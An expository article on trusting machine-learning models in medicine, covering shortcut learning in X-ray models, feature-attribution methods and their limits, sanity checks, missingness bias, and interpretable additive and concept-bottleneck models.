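# Reliable machine learning for expert users: explaining, debugging and guaranteeing what models do

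## What it means to have grounds for trusting a model

Machine learning makes software from examples. To estimate the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand, a programmer could try to write rules about growth plates and wrist bones. With machine learning, the programmer instead gathers thousands of hand X-rays labeled with the correct ages, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs come close to those ages. The resulting function, called a model, may contain millions of numbers. Nobody chose them or can readily say what a given one does.

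Doctors already work with such models. By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled medical devices, 1,039 of them for imaging, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72 percent of respondents reported using AI in their practice. Most of that use was for paperwork and research summaries, but 17 percent used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12 percent in 2024.

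A doctor in that position has to decide when to rely on a model and when to overrule it. Three kinds of grounds can support the decision: an explanation of the model's predictions, a search for its faults, and a guarantee that holds under stated conditions. They are needed because the usual evidence, a high test score, can mislead.

### Training, testing and shortcuts

A model receives features, which are pieces of input such as a patch of pixels, a word or a blood pressure reading. In training, each example also carries a label, the answer the model should give. Write the features of example i as xᵢ, its label as yᵢ, and the model's adjustable numbers as θ. Training searches for the θ that makes the total penalty as small as possible:

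minimise over θ: Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here f is the model and ℓ is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the label. No term in this expression refers to bones, so the model can rely on any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss.

Builders check a trained model on examples they held back. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) split their data in the standard way, assigning 70 percent of patients to training, 10 percent to tuning (choosing settings such as when to stop) and 20 percent to a test set kept out of the learning process. The test score estimates how well the model will do on new patients, provided they resemble those in the test set.

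Suppose the hand X-rays came from two hospitals, and that one of them stamps a tag in the corner of every image and supplied all the youngest children. A model can then use the tag to sort children by age group without using the bones. A pattern like this is called a spurious correlation, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained models with this defect to see whether explanations would expose it.

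The held-out images do not reveal which rule the model learned, because they came from the same two hospitals. On those images, the rule "tag means young child" gives the same answers as a sound rule about growth plates, so both earn the same score, and ten times as many test images from those hospitals would not separate them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned position instead of shape. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes.

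Moving the shapes is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. The tag-reading model would undergo such a shift at a third hospital that stamps no tags on its images. Shift can also worsen the performance of a model that has no shortcut, for instance when a new scanner produces darker images than any in the training set.

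Zech and colleagues documented a natural case in 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York and in 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one; guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reached 0.861. It scored this high because about 91 percent of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80 percent of those without it came from NIH. The rule therefore ranks about 73 percent of sick–healthy pairs correctly and ties on another 25 percent, with each tie counting as half.

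A neural network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on their pooled test set. Within Mount Sinai alone it scored 0.805 and within NIH alone 0.733, so much of the pooled score came from telling the hospitals apart. A second network identified the source of more than 99.9 percent of the images from these two systems, in part from a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. At the third system, in Indiana, the pneumonia model scored 0.815, somewhat better than models trained on either hospital alone did there. Pooling the data had therefore not obviously harmed the model, but it had made the test score a poor predictor of how the model would do at a new hospital.

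A follow-up experiment by the same group is more worrying. They drew training sets with the same size and overall disease rate, varying only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. With an even split, the model scored 0.739 on the internal test and 0.732 in Indiana. When almost all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so the external scores have wide margins of error, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be due to chance.

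Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They then built test sets that matched patients with and without fractures on other variables. Matching on patient traits such as age, body mass and recent falls lowered the AUC to 0.67. Matching on hospital variables as well, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, lowered it to 0.52, which is no better than guessing. An earlier hip fracture model from another group kept its AUC of 0.99 after the same kind of matching, so the defect is not inevitable. However, that test had fewer recorded variables to match on.

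Testing a model at other hospitals, known as external validation, catches shortcuts that work only locally, but some shortcuts work everywhere. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. A model that detects drains will therefore do well at many hospitals, but will miss the patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no drain yet. Zech and colleagues raised this case in 2018, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) still uses it to test repairs. Even external validation is uncommon. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images, could confirm independent external validation in 173 of them.

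### Explanation, debugging and guarantee

An explanation addresses why the model gave a particular output. For the hand X-ray, it might be a heat map that scores each patch of the image by its importance to the predicted age. If the corner with the tag scores highly, a radiologist has evidence that the model relied on the tag, which no accuracy figure could have provided.

The map covers only one image and gives no error rate. It may also be wrong about the model. A network can detect a cue without its output depending on that cue, and it is hard to tell from outside whether the output does. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a component of an image network that focused on text in the corner of the image in 62 percent of 200 chest X-rays. When they switched that component off in a diagnostic classifier, 5 percent of the diagnoses changed,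 and changes were no more frequent on the images where it had focused on the text than on the rest. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same signal. They may be right, but the result fits equally well with a classifier that detects the text and makes little use of it.

Debugging means finding out where a model goes wrong and why. People can compare error rates on tagged and untagged images, paint over the tag and count the predictions that change, or look for the training examples that led the model to rely on the tag. Badgeley and colleagues were debugging when they matched their test patients. Such a search covers only the faults that somebody thought to look for, or had the data to look for. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient from emergency X-rays with 100 percent accuracy, and Zech and colleagues worked out the reason only afterwards, by going through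 images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one department's pictures with black and white reversed. Finding no faults is some reassurance, though how much depends on how hard and how widely people looked. Any fault they do find still has to be repaired.

A guarantee states what cannot happen, or how often it can happen, under given assumptions. It comes in two forms. One is a proof about a particular input. For a hand X-ray x, it might establish that f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ that differs from x only in the corner patch. With that in hand, nobody needs to wonder whether the tag affected this child's result. The other form is statistical. Instead of a single age group the model returns a set of age groups C(X), and the guarantee reads

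P( Y ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 0.9

where Y is the true age group: the set contains the right answer for at least 90 percent of patients, as long as future patients resemble the ones used to calibrate the method.

Guarantees are the most exact of the three and in a way the narrowest. A model that uses only the tag can satisfy the 90 percent statement at the two original hospitals. At the third hospital, the assumption about future patients fails, so the guarantee no longer holds, and the people using it get no warning. The proof about the corner patch shows that the prediction will not change, but the prediction could still be wrong.

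This three-part division follows the research programme of Eric Wong, a computer scientist who says on a University of Pennsylvania page that he studies how to "understand, debug, and guarantee the behavior of machine learning models". Schmidt Sciences made Wong an AI2050 fellow in 2024. Its biography of him uses nearly the same words, but the project it lists is narrower and deals with the robustness of generative AI against misuse. Wong's group, the Brachio Lab, works with surgeons and cosmologists. Many groups, most of them unconnected to Penn, developed the tools and produced much of the evidence about when they fail.

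### The expert user

The expert users of a model, such as clinicians, surgeons and cosmologists, know the subject but not the network. Developers are usually in the opposite position, so either group alone can miss a fault like the hospital tag. A developer can see that the model depends on a bright patch in the corner of an X-ray, but it takes someone who reads X-rays to tell whether the patch is a tag or a piece of anatomy. Adebayo and colleagues accept that only domain expertise can settle whether a signal is spurious.

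The two can also do different things with what they learn. A developer who finds a fault can collect new data or retrain the model. A clinician at the bedside can accept the output, override it or order another test, usually within minutes. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026), a position paper Wong co-authored, draws a similar distinction between what different audiences need. Developers need analysis at the level of individual data points and methods for changing the model's behaviour. Domain experts need explanations that use the features of their own field, and auditors need summaries of the whole system.

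In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten intensive care and emergency doctors at a children's hospital in Toronto about what they wanted from a model. The intensive care doctors imagined an alarm for a cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. They wanted to know which variables had driven the alarm, so that they could compare its basis with their own judgement. They also wanted a measure of certainty, partly because they already had too many alarms, and they wanted to know what the model had not taken into account, such as a missing piece of the patient's history. They accepted imperfect accuracy if the reasons for it were clear. Examples of similar past patients, a kind of explanation popular among researchers, held little appeal when time was short. The sample was small and friendly, since it consisted of ten people who already knew something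 about machine learning, so these answers are better evidence of what a clinician might need than of what clinicians in general want.

Scientists can also use explanations to look for discoveries. A model's reliance on an unfamiliar pattern gives a clinician reason to be suspicious, but it might point a cosmologist to something new. Wong's group trains models on simulated universes in the hope of learning about dark matter and how galaxies form, so a model that used only what cosmologists already knew would be of little interest. But an unfamiliar pattern may just as easily be an artefact of the simulation, similar to a hospital tag in the medical case.

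### Why experts have stayed away

Researchers have produced many explanation methods over about a decade, but their intended users have largely not adopted them. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Where explanations were in use, the users were mostly machine learning engineers checking their own models. Even the one healthcare system among the deployments they tabulated, a model concerned with access to Medicare, delivered its explanations to engineers. The problem was still being raised in July 2025, when Wong asked in *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge*, at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, "why have domain experts largely stayed away?"

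Wong sees the obstacle as one of translation. An expert who receives a heat map does not know what to do with it, because its exact meaning is unclear and it does not match the way the expert thinks. The talk proposed a remedy for each problem. Explanations with certified guarantees would have a precise meaning, since a bright patch would come with a mathematical statement about what happens to the prediction when other parts of the image change. Benchmarks built with specialists would measure whether an explanation uses the concepts of their field.

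This seems right and fits what the Toronto doctors asked for, but it is probably incomplete. Orgad and colleagues add more mundane causes: journals and conferences reward new methods over demonstrated uses, the software requires close knowledge of a network's internals, and most methods need access to those internals, which the owners of commercial models seldom give. Doctors may also care more about validation of safety and efficacy, which even a well-translated explanation does not provide. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88 percent said such validation would be important in getting them to adopt AI, the highest figure for any factor.

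## Scoring the inputs behind a prediction

Several popular methods can produce a heat map like the one for the hand X-ray, but they define importance differently. So the same patch can be bright under one method and dark under another, even when the software works correctly.

These methods are post-hoc, meaning they apply to a finished model that wasn't designed to be explained. Each returns a feature attribution, which is one number per feature for a single prediction. Below, x = (x₁, …, x_d) denotes the d features of a single case, and f(x) is the model's output, such as a probability of disease.

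### Four definitions of importance

The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

φⱼ = ∂f/∂xⱼ, evaluated at x

The gradient with respect to feature j is the rate at which the output changes when feature j changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays the same. Software for training neural networks already computes gradients, so finding one for every pixel in an image takes little more computation than making a prediction. Researchers call the resulting picture a saliency map. Because these maps tend to look noisy, SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added.

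LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no slopes and therefore works on any model. It makes many altered copies of x, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results. In the version used by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, the scores are the coefficients β that minimise

E[ (β·x′ − f(x′))² ] + λ‖β‖²

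where x′ is a randomly altered copy. The first term measures how badly the linear formula matches the model, and the second keeps the coefficients small. The user has to decide how to alter the copies, for instance by adding noise to a blood pressure or by blanking out parts of an image.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are features and the winnings are the model's output. The calculation needs a value v(S) for every subset S of the features, meaning the output when only those features are present. Most models cannot run with a blood pressure missing, so the usual version of SHAP fills the gaps with values from other patients and averages the outputs. The score is then

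φⱼ = Σ over S without j: [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

This amounts to adding the features one at a time in every possible order, recording how much the output changes when feature j is added, and averaging those changes. Since d features have 2^d subsets, software usually works from a sample of them. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that many consider SHAP the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. In their example, a patient has a predicted risk of 15 percent, while the average is 10 percent. SHAP might divide the five extra percentage points into +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medications.

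Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input x′, often an all-black image, moves in a straight line to x and adds up the slopes on the way:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

A small example shows how the definitions differ. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, as if two drugs caused a side effect only in combination, and explain the output at (1, 1) against a baseline of (0, 0). The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 1, so by symmetry the gradient scores both features 1. For Shapley, v is 1 for both features together and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature enters first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each averages 0.5. For Integrated Gradients, the slope at the point (α, α) on the line is α, and ∫₀¹ α dα is also 0.5. LIME can give either answer, depending on how the copies are made. A linear fit with an intercept has slopes of 1 and 1 if the copies are (1, 1) plus a little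 independent noise, and 0.5 and 0.5 if they switch each feature between 1 and 0 and are weighted equally.

All of these numbers are correct. Reducing either drug slightly lowers the effect at the full rate of 1, and the total effect of 1 divides evenly between the two drugs. But the numbers measure different things, and a heat map does not show which one was measured.

### What a score can reveal about the model

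The scores of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. This property is completeness:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E f(X)

where X is drawn from the baseline, which may be one input or a whole dataset. The gradient lacks it, since 1 + 1 is not 1. A second property, linearity, concerns models that are sums of separate one-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). It requires the score of feature j to be the same as if fⱼ were the entire model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for reasonably smooth models. Many users see them as reasons to trust these methods over the plain gradient.

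A drawback of completeness is that it can force a score of 0 on a feature that matters at the input. For example, the one-feature model f(t) = t² − t outputs 0 at both the baseline t = 0 and the input t = 1, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 0. Yet the slope at the input is 2·1 − 1 = 1, so increasing t from there raises the output. Integrated Gradients gives 0 because the slope is negative on the first half of the path and positive on the second, and the halves cancel.

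Bilodeau and colleagues turned this into a general theorem, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. They treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. A doctor might want to know whether predicted risk rises or falls when blood pressure goes up a little. Let F₀ be the set of models with the first behaviour near x, and F₁ the set with the second. The doctor sees only the attribution φ and decides for F₁ with some probability h(φ). Two numbers grade the decision rule h:

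specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(φ) over all models in F₀

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(φ) over all models in F₁

A doctor who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets a specificity and a sensitivity that sum to 1. The theorem states that with a complete and linear method, no rule does better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The proof requires two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the small window around xⱼ that the doctor is asking about, as a black image or a training set nearly always does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that, for any model in it, the class also contains models that behave the same way inside the window and follow any straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition because the common ReLU type computes piecewise linear functions.

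Now take a model that depends on feature j alone. Completeness forces its score to be

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E fⱼ(Xⱼ)

The model's behaviour near x fixes the first term, but the second depends on outputs at baseline values that may be far from x. Changing the line's slope outside the window can therefore give φⱼ any value without changing the model near x. By linearity, the same argument holds for models with many features. Blood pressure can therefore get the same score in two models even if, near x, predicted risk rises with blood pressure in one and falls in the other.

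This theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP. Later papers sometimes misstate it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), for example, describes it as a proof that no method can have both properties.

The theorem concerns worst cases over a whole class of models, so networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method to infer whether raising a feature raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To get the true answers, they varied the feature by up to 10 percent of its range and reran the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes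 did much better, though nothing indicated in advance when they would. On the images, every method was close to guessing, but this is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems because the features were single pixels, and a radiologist would ask about a region.

The theorem does not rule out every use of these methods. If the model is linear, all of them recover its behaviour. The gradient correctly indicates whether the output responds to small enough changes, although how small depends on the model. SHAP is still a sound way to divide the gap between a patient's prediction and the average, but it is a mistake to treat that division as a forecast of what the model would do if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues found this mistake in a study of cancer trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio,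 a conclusion that may be true but that the values do not establish.

Their remedy is to state the question exactly and then put it to the model directly. To learn whether a network reacts to a watermark, one can vary the watermark's pixels at random and watch the output. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L times the change in the input. For a single feature varied over a range δ, n random trials detect a reaction of size ε with probability of at least

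1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials already give 92 percent. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, however. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs of the model for a 90 percent chance of detection. That is affordable for one question about ten pixels, but hopeless for an open-ended search through a whole image.

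Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, found similar negative results for other methods on tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some way the model might treat other cases that the prediction alone does not rule out. Gradients are not informative for differentiable functions in general, because a function's slope at one input does not restrict its values at any other input, however close. SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Collecting explanations for many patients, which is common practice, does not solve the problem.

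Both methods become informative once the user knows that the model is simple, for instance that its slopes change slowly or that its trees are shallow. An explanation counts as informative here even if it rules out very little. Still, the result suggests that a heat map should come with some assurance about how the model behaves around the case, such as the stability certificates that a later section describes.

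### Maps that barely depend on the model

An attribution can also fail by hardly depending on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for this. The first replaces a trained image network's weights, the numbers set in training, with random ones, working from the output layer back towards the input. This destroys everything the network learned, so a map that explains the network should change beyond recognition. The second compares maps from networks trained on randomly shuffled labels with maps from networks trained on the correct labels.

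Gradient maps passed, as did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from one of a network's late layers. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which are known for crisp, attractive pictures, failed. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failures to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without a trained model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a similar case, in which a map for a photograph of a bird is made by multiplying the gradient by the image. The bird's outline stays visible however much of the network is random, because the multiplication puts the image back into the map. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed.

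Such a map would be dangerous on an X-ray because it would trace the bones neatly, and a radiologist would naturally conclude that the network had relied on them.

Passing the checks proves little, though, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass too. Recent work has also made the results look less reliable, because they depend on how one compares two maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports randomisation tests on a network for medical images. One type of map failed badly when judged by cosine similarity, scoring 0.963 against its original after the weights were randomised, where 1 means the same pattern. But it passed when judged by its highest-scoring patches, since only 10.9 percent of those in the top 10 percent before randomisation were still there afterwards, about what chance would produce. Cosine similarity is a poor guide for smooth maps without negative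 values, because they resemble one another whatever they show.

Newer versions of the test are designed to reduce such accidents. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes one that averages the results over noisy copies of each input. The original problem persists in at least one recent method, SplitLRP. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found that SplitLRP's maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals when the last three feed-forward layers of an image network were randomized.

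### When explanations disagree

Someone who checks a heat map against a second method will often get a conflicting explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods put the features in the same order.

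Much of this is the x₁·x₂ example on a larger scale. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between comparable explanations to two choices: how to fill in absent features, and how to divide up effects that several features produce jointly. The first choice matters even within SHAP. The usual version fills in absent features without regard to the ones present, so it may pair an adult's height with an infant's weight. The alternative uses only cases consistent with the features present. This avoids impossible patients, but it can give a high score to a feature the model never uses because that feature is correlated with one it does use. The two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, which medical measurements seldom are. *GRANITE* looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree, so that the choice of method makes little difference there, rather than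 recommending one method.

Explanations can also differ because the underlying models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to models whose predictions matched and found that their attributions could still diverge. Attributions can also change when the same kind of model is trained again from a different random starting point. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may rely more on the first and the next run more on the second. In a credit model, SHAP might rank income first in about half of the runs and the ratio of debt to income first in the rest. Caraker and colleagues found this instability in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

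They also proved that no method can avoid it, because when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be true to each individual model, stay the same across training runs, and order every feature without ties. Their solution allows ties. Averaging the SHAP scores of 25 or more retrained models brought reversals below 1 percent, but it ranks interchangeable features as equal. This seems a good tradeoff for a scientist who wants to know which variables the data support. It is less useful to a clinician whose hospital runs one particular model, because the average describes a family of models, and the hospital's model may still rely almost entirely on one feature of a correlated pair.

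In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, the philosophers of science Schuster and Boge (2025) argue that agreement between explanation methods counts as evidence only if the methods have the same explanatory goal. Each method must also give similar explanations for similar cases and models, and different explanations for different ones. Two methods that both trace outlines will agree on every image but reveal nothing about the network. On this view, the 2018 sanity checks exposed that defect. Schuster and Boge accept that consistent explanations can still be wrong.

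Every attribution rests on assumptions, so Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist would help a user see when two maps measure different things, though it would not settle disagreements.

### Blanked-out features and deliberate deception

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all run the model on artificial inputs. An X-ray with black squares over half of it is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may respond to the squares themselves, a distortion called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows this bias in a network that detects brain tumours on MRI scans. Blacking out irrelevant patches changed the network's prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A method that scores patches by how much the tumour prediction drops when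 they are blacked out would mark these irrelevant patches as important.

The errors are not random, since masking pushes this network towards "healthy". Sridhar and colleagues therefore measure the bias by comparing how often the model chooses each class on masked and on complete inputs. Earlier remedies filled the gaps with realistic content, retrained the model on masked inputs or altered its architecture. Theirs, MCal, leaves the model alone and corrects its outputs. If z is the list of raw scores that the model gives the classes, MCal replaces it with

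Wz + b

and chooses the numbers in W and b so that the corrected answer on a masked input matches the original answer on the complete one. For two classes this means fitting six numbers, and standard training is sure to find the best values.

MCal was tested on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. It repeatedly reduced the bias more than retraining did, though retraining worked better on the brain scans. On those scans, MCal also improved LIME and SHAP. The features they ranked highest better preserved the original prediction when used on their own.

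This repair is impressive for one that requires so little, but it has limits. The fitting process uses the original answer as its target even when the mask covers the tumour, where a sound model ought to answer differently. The measure of bias compares only overall class frequencies, so it can fall to zero while the model still misclassifies individual masked scans. The improved explanations describe the corrected model, so a hospital would also have to use that model for its predictions.

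In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited the same weakness to fool LIME and SHAP. Suppose a lender wants to use race in its decisions without being caught. It trains a detector that separates real applications from the artificial ones that explanation methods create. Its model uses race on the real applications and a harmless rule on the artificial ones. LIME and SHAP query the model mostly on artificial inputs, so race receives a low score even though it decides every real case.

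Günther and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple case in which two features are always equal in real data, so every case lies on the diagonal x₁ = x₂. SHAP also evaluates the model off the diagonal, where no real case falls. Someone who alters the model there can change the SHAP scores without changing any prediction on real data.

MCal would not expose the lender, because it only rescales the model's outputs, and on artificial inputs those outputs do not depend on race. The better defence is to test the effect of race directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in race and comparing the decisions. This works if the altered applications are realistic enough to pass the lender's detector and the lender lets outsiders query the model.

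## Models built so that their explanation is their computation

The lender can make SHAP scores misleading because they are calculated separately from the lending decisions. Some models avoid this separation by computing each prediction as a sum of parts that a person can inspect, so the list of parts is the explanation. This restricts the form a model can take, and the main dispute is over how much the restriction reduces accuracy.

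### Additive models and the asthma rule

In an additive model, each feature contributes through its own curve:

risk score = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve that can take almost any shape during training, and the last sum covers a few pairs of features that matter jointly. The score is in log odds, so adding one point multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 2.7. A doctor can view every curve as a graph and every pair's effect as a small heat map.

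Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 11 percent of whom died. The model lowered the predicted risk of death for patients with asthma, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The model was meant to identify patients who could safely stay out of hospital, so relying on this pattern would have kept out some of those who most needed hospital care.

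The records came from a mid-1990s project that had found the same rule. Its most accurate models were neural networks, but the team found the rule in a less accurate model that produced readable rules. The team could have corrected the networks for asthma, but nobody could tell what else needed correcting, so it rejected them and used logistic regression, a simpler method.

In the additive model, a person can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it. Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason. An odd curve for heart rate led them to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the records coded normal rates as zero.

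The asthma rule also holds for the test patients, so a better test score would not have exposed it. In a talk titled *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, while a doctor is deciding what care to give. Only someone who knows how people will use the model can tell whether it needs repair.

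The curves show correlations, not causes, and they can change when someone removes a feature and retrains the model. Deleting asthma and retraining might shift part of the pattern to a related feature such as wheezing. Editing the asthma term directly avoids this shift, though related terms may already reflect some of the pattern.

The additive model lost little accuracy by being readable. It reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for random forests, two methods that combine many decision trees. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it tied with boosted trees at 0.783. The additive model for this second task had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to check in full, but a doctor could still sort them by their contribution to one patient's risk.

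### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand rather than explain ones they cannot. Part of the argument is Rudin's finding that simple models are usually about as accurate as complex ones when the features already have a meaning, as age and blood pressure do.

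The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm found it by minimising

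(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, a rule is kept only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the exact minimum can be very slow, but it took under a minute on these data.

Rudin also argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to what the model computes. If it were, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. This argument is persuasive against an explanation that imitates the whole model, such as a simple formula fitted to its outputs, but it does not apply to one that makes a narrower claim. For example, the statement "no change to this corner patch can alter the prediction" can be exactly true even though it leaves out almost everything about the network.

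The criticism of heat maps is harder to answer. A heat map shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produces almost identical maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

Critics of Rudin usually reply that readable models lose accuracy on images and text, where a single pixel or word means little alone. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, but expects that networks can gain some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. The evidence so far is less encouraging. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested three earlier designs with built-in attributions on photographs from the ImageNet-S dataset. The three designs misclassified 50, 54 and 87 percent of the images, compared with 10 percent for an ordinary network. Two of them ran on different underlying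 networks, so the restriction on their form may not account for the whole gap.

Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule would be demanding for tables of patient data, but it would often have no effect for X-rays until interpretable image models improve.

### Concepts that an expert can correct

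One way to bring readable features to images is to make a network produce them first. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, use one network, g, to predict named concepts from the image and a second, f, to predict the label from those concepts:

ĉ = g(x),  ŷ = f(ĉ)

The main example uses knee X-rays labelled with the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts are findings that radiologists grade, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The image affects the final prediction only through these ten numbers. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can overwrite its number and f will recompute the severity.

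On 36,369 knee X-ray examples, the best versions had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418, slightly lower than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best version misidentified 19.9 percent, against 17.5 percent for an ordinary network. Replacing two of the predicted knee concepts with their true values cut the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections came from the dataset's labels, so the experiment didn't test whether a busy radiologist would make them.

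Concepts also gave some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's error rose to 63 percent, compared with 48 to 50 percent for the concept models. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, so it appears on many backgrounds and the background predicts it poorly.

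These results depend on concept labels for the training images, which specialists must usually supply. They also depend on the scores carrying only the information that their names suggest, and often they carry more. Most concept models pass f a continuous score instead of a yes or no. Suppose X-rays with bone spurs score around 0.91 if they come from one hospital and 0.94 if they come from another. Both scores mean "bone spur present", but f can use the difference to identify the hospital. Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the condition for concept i as

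I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

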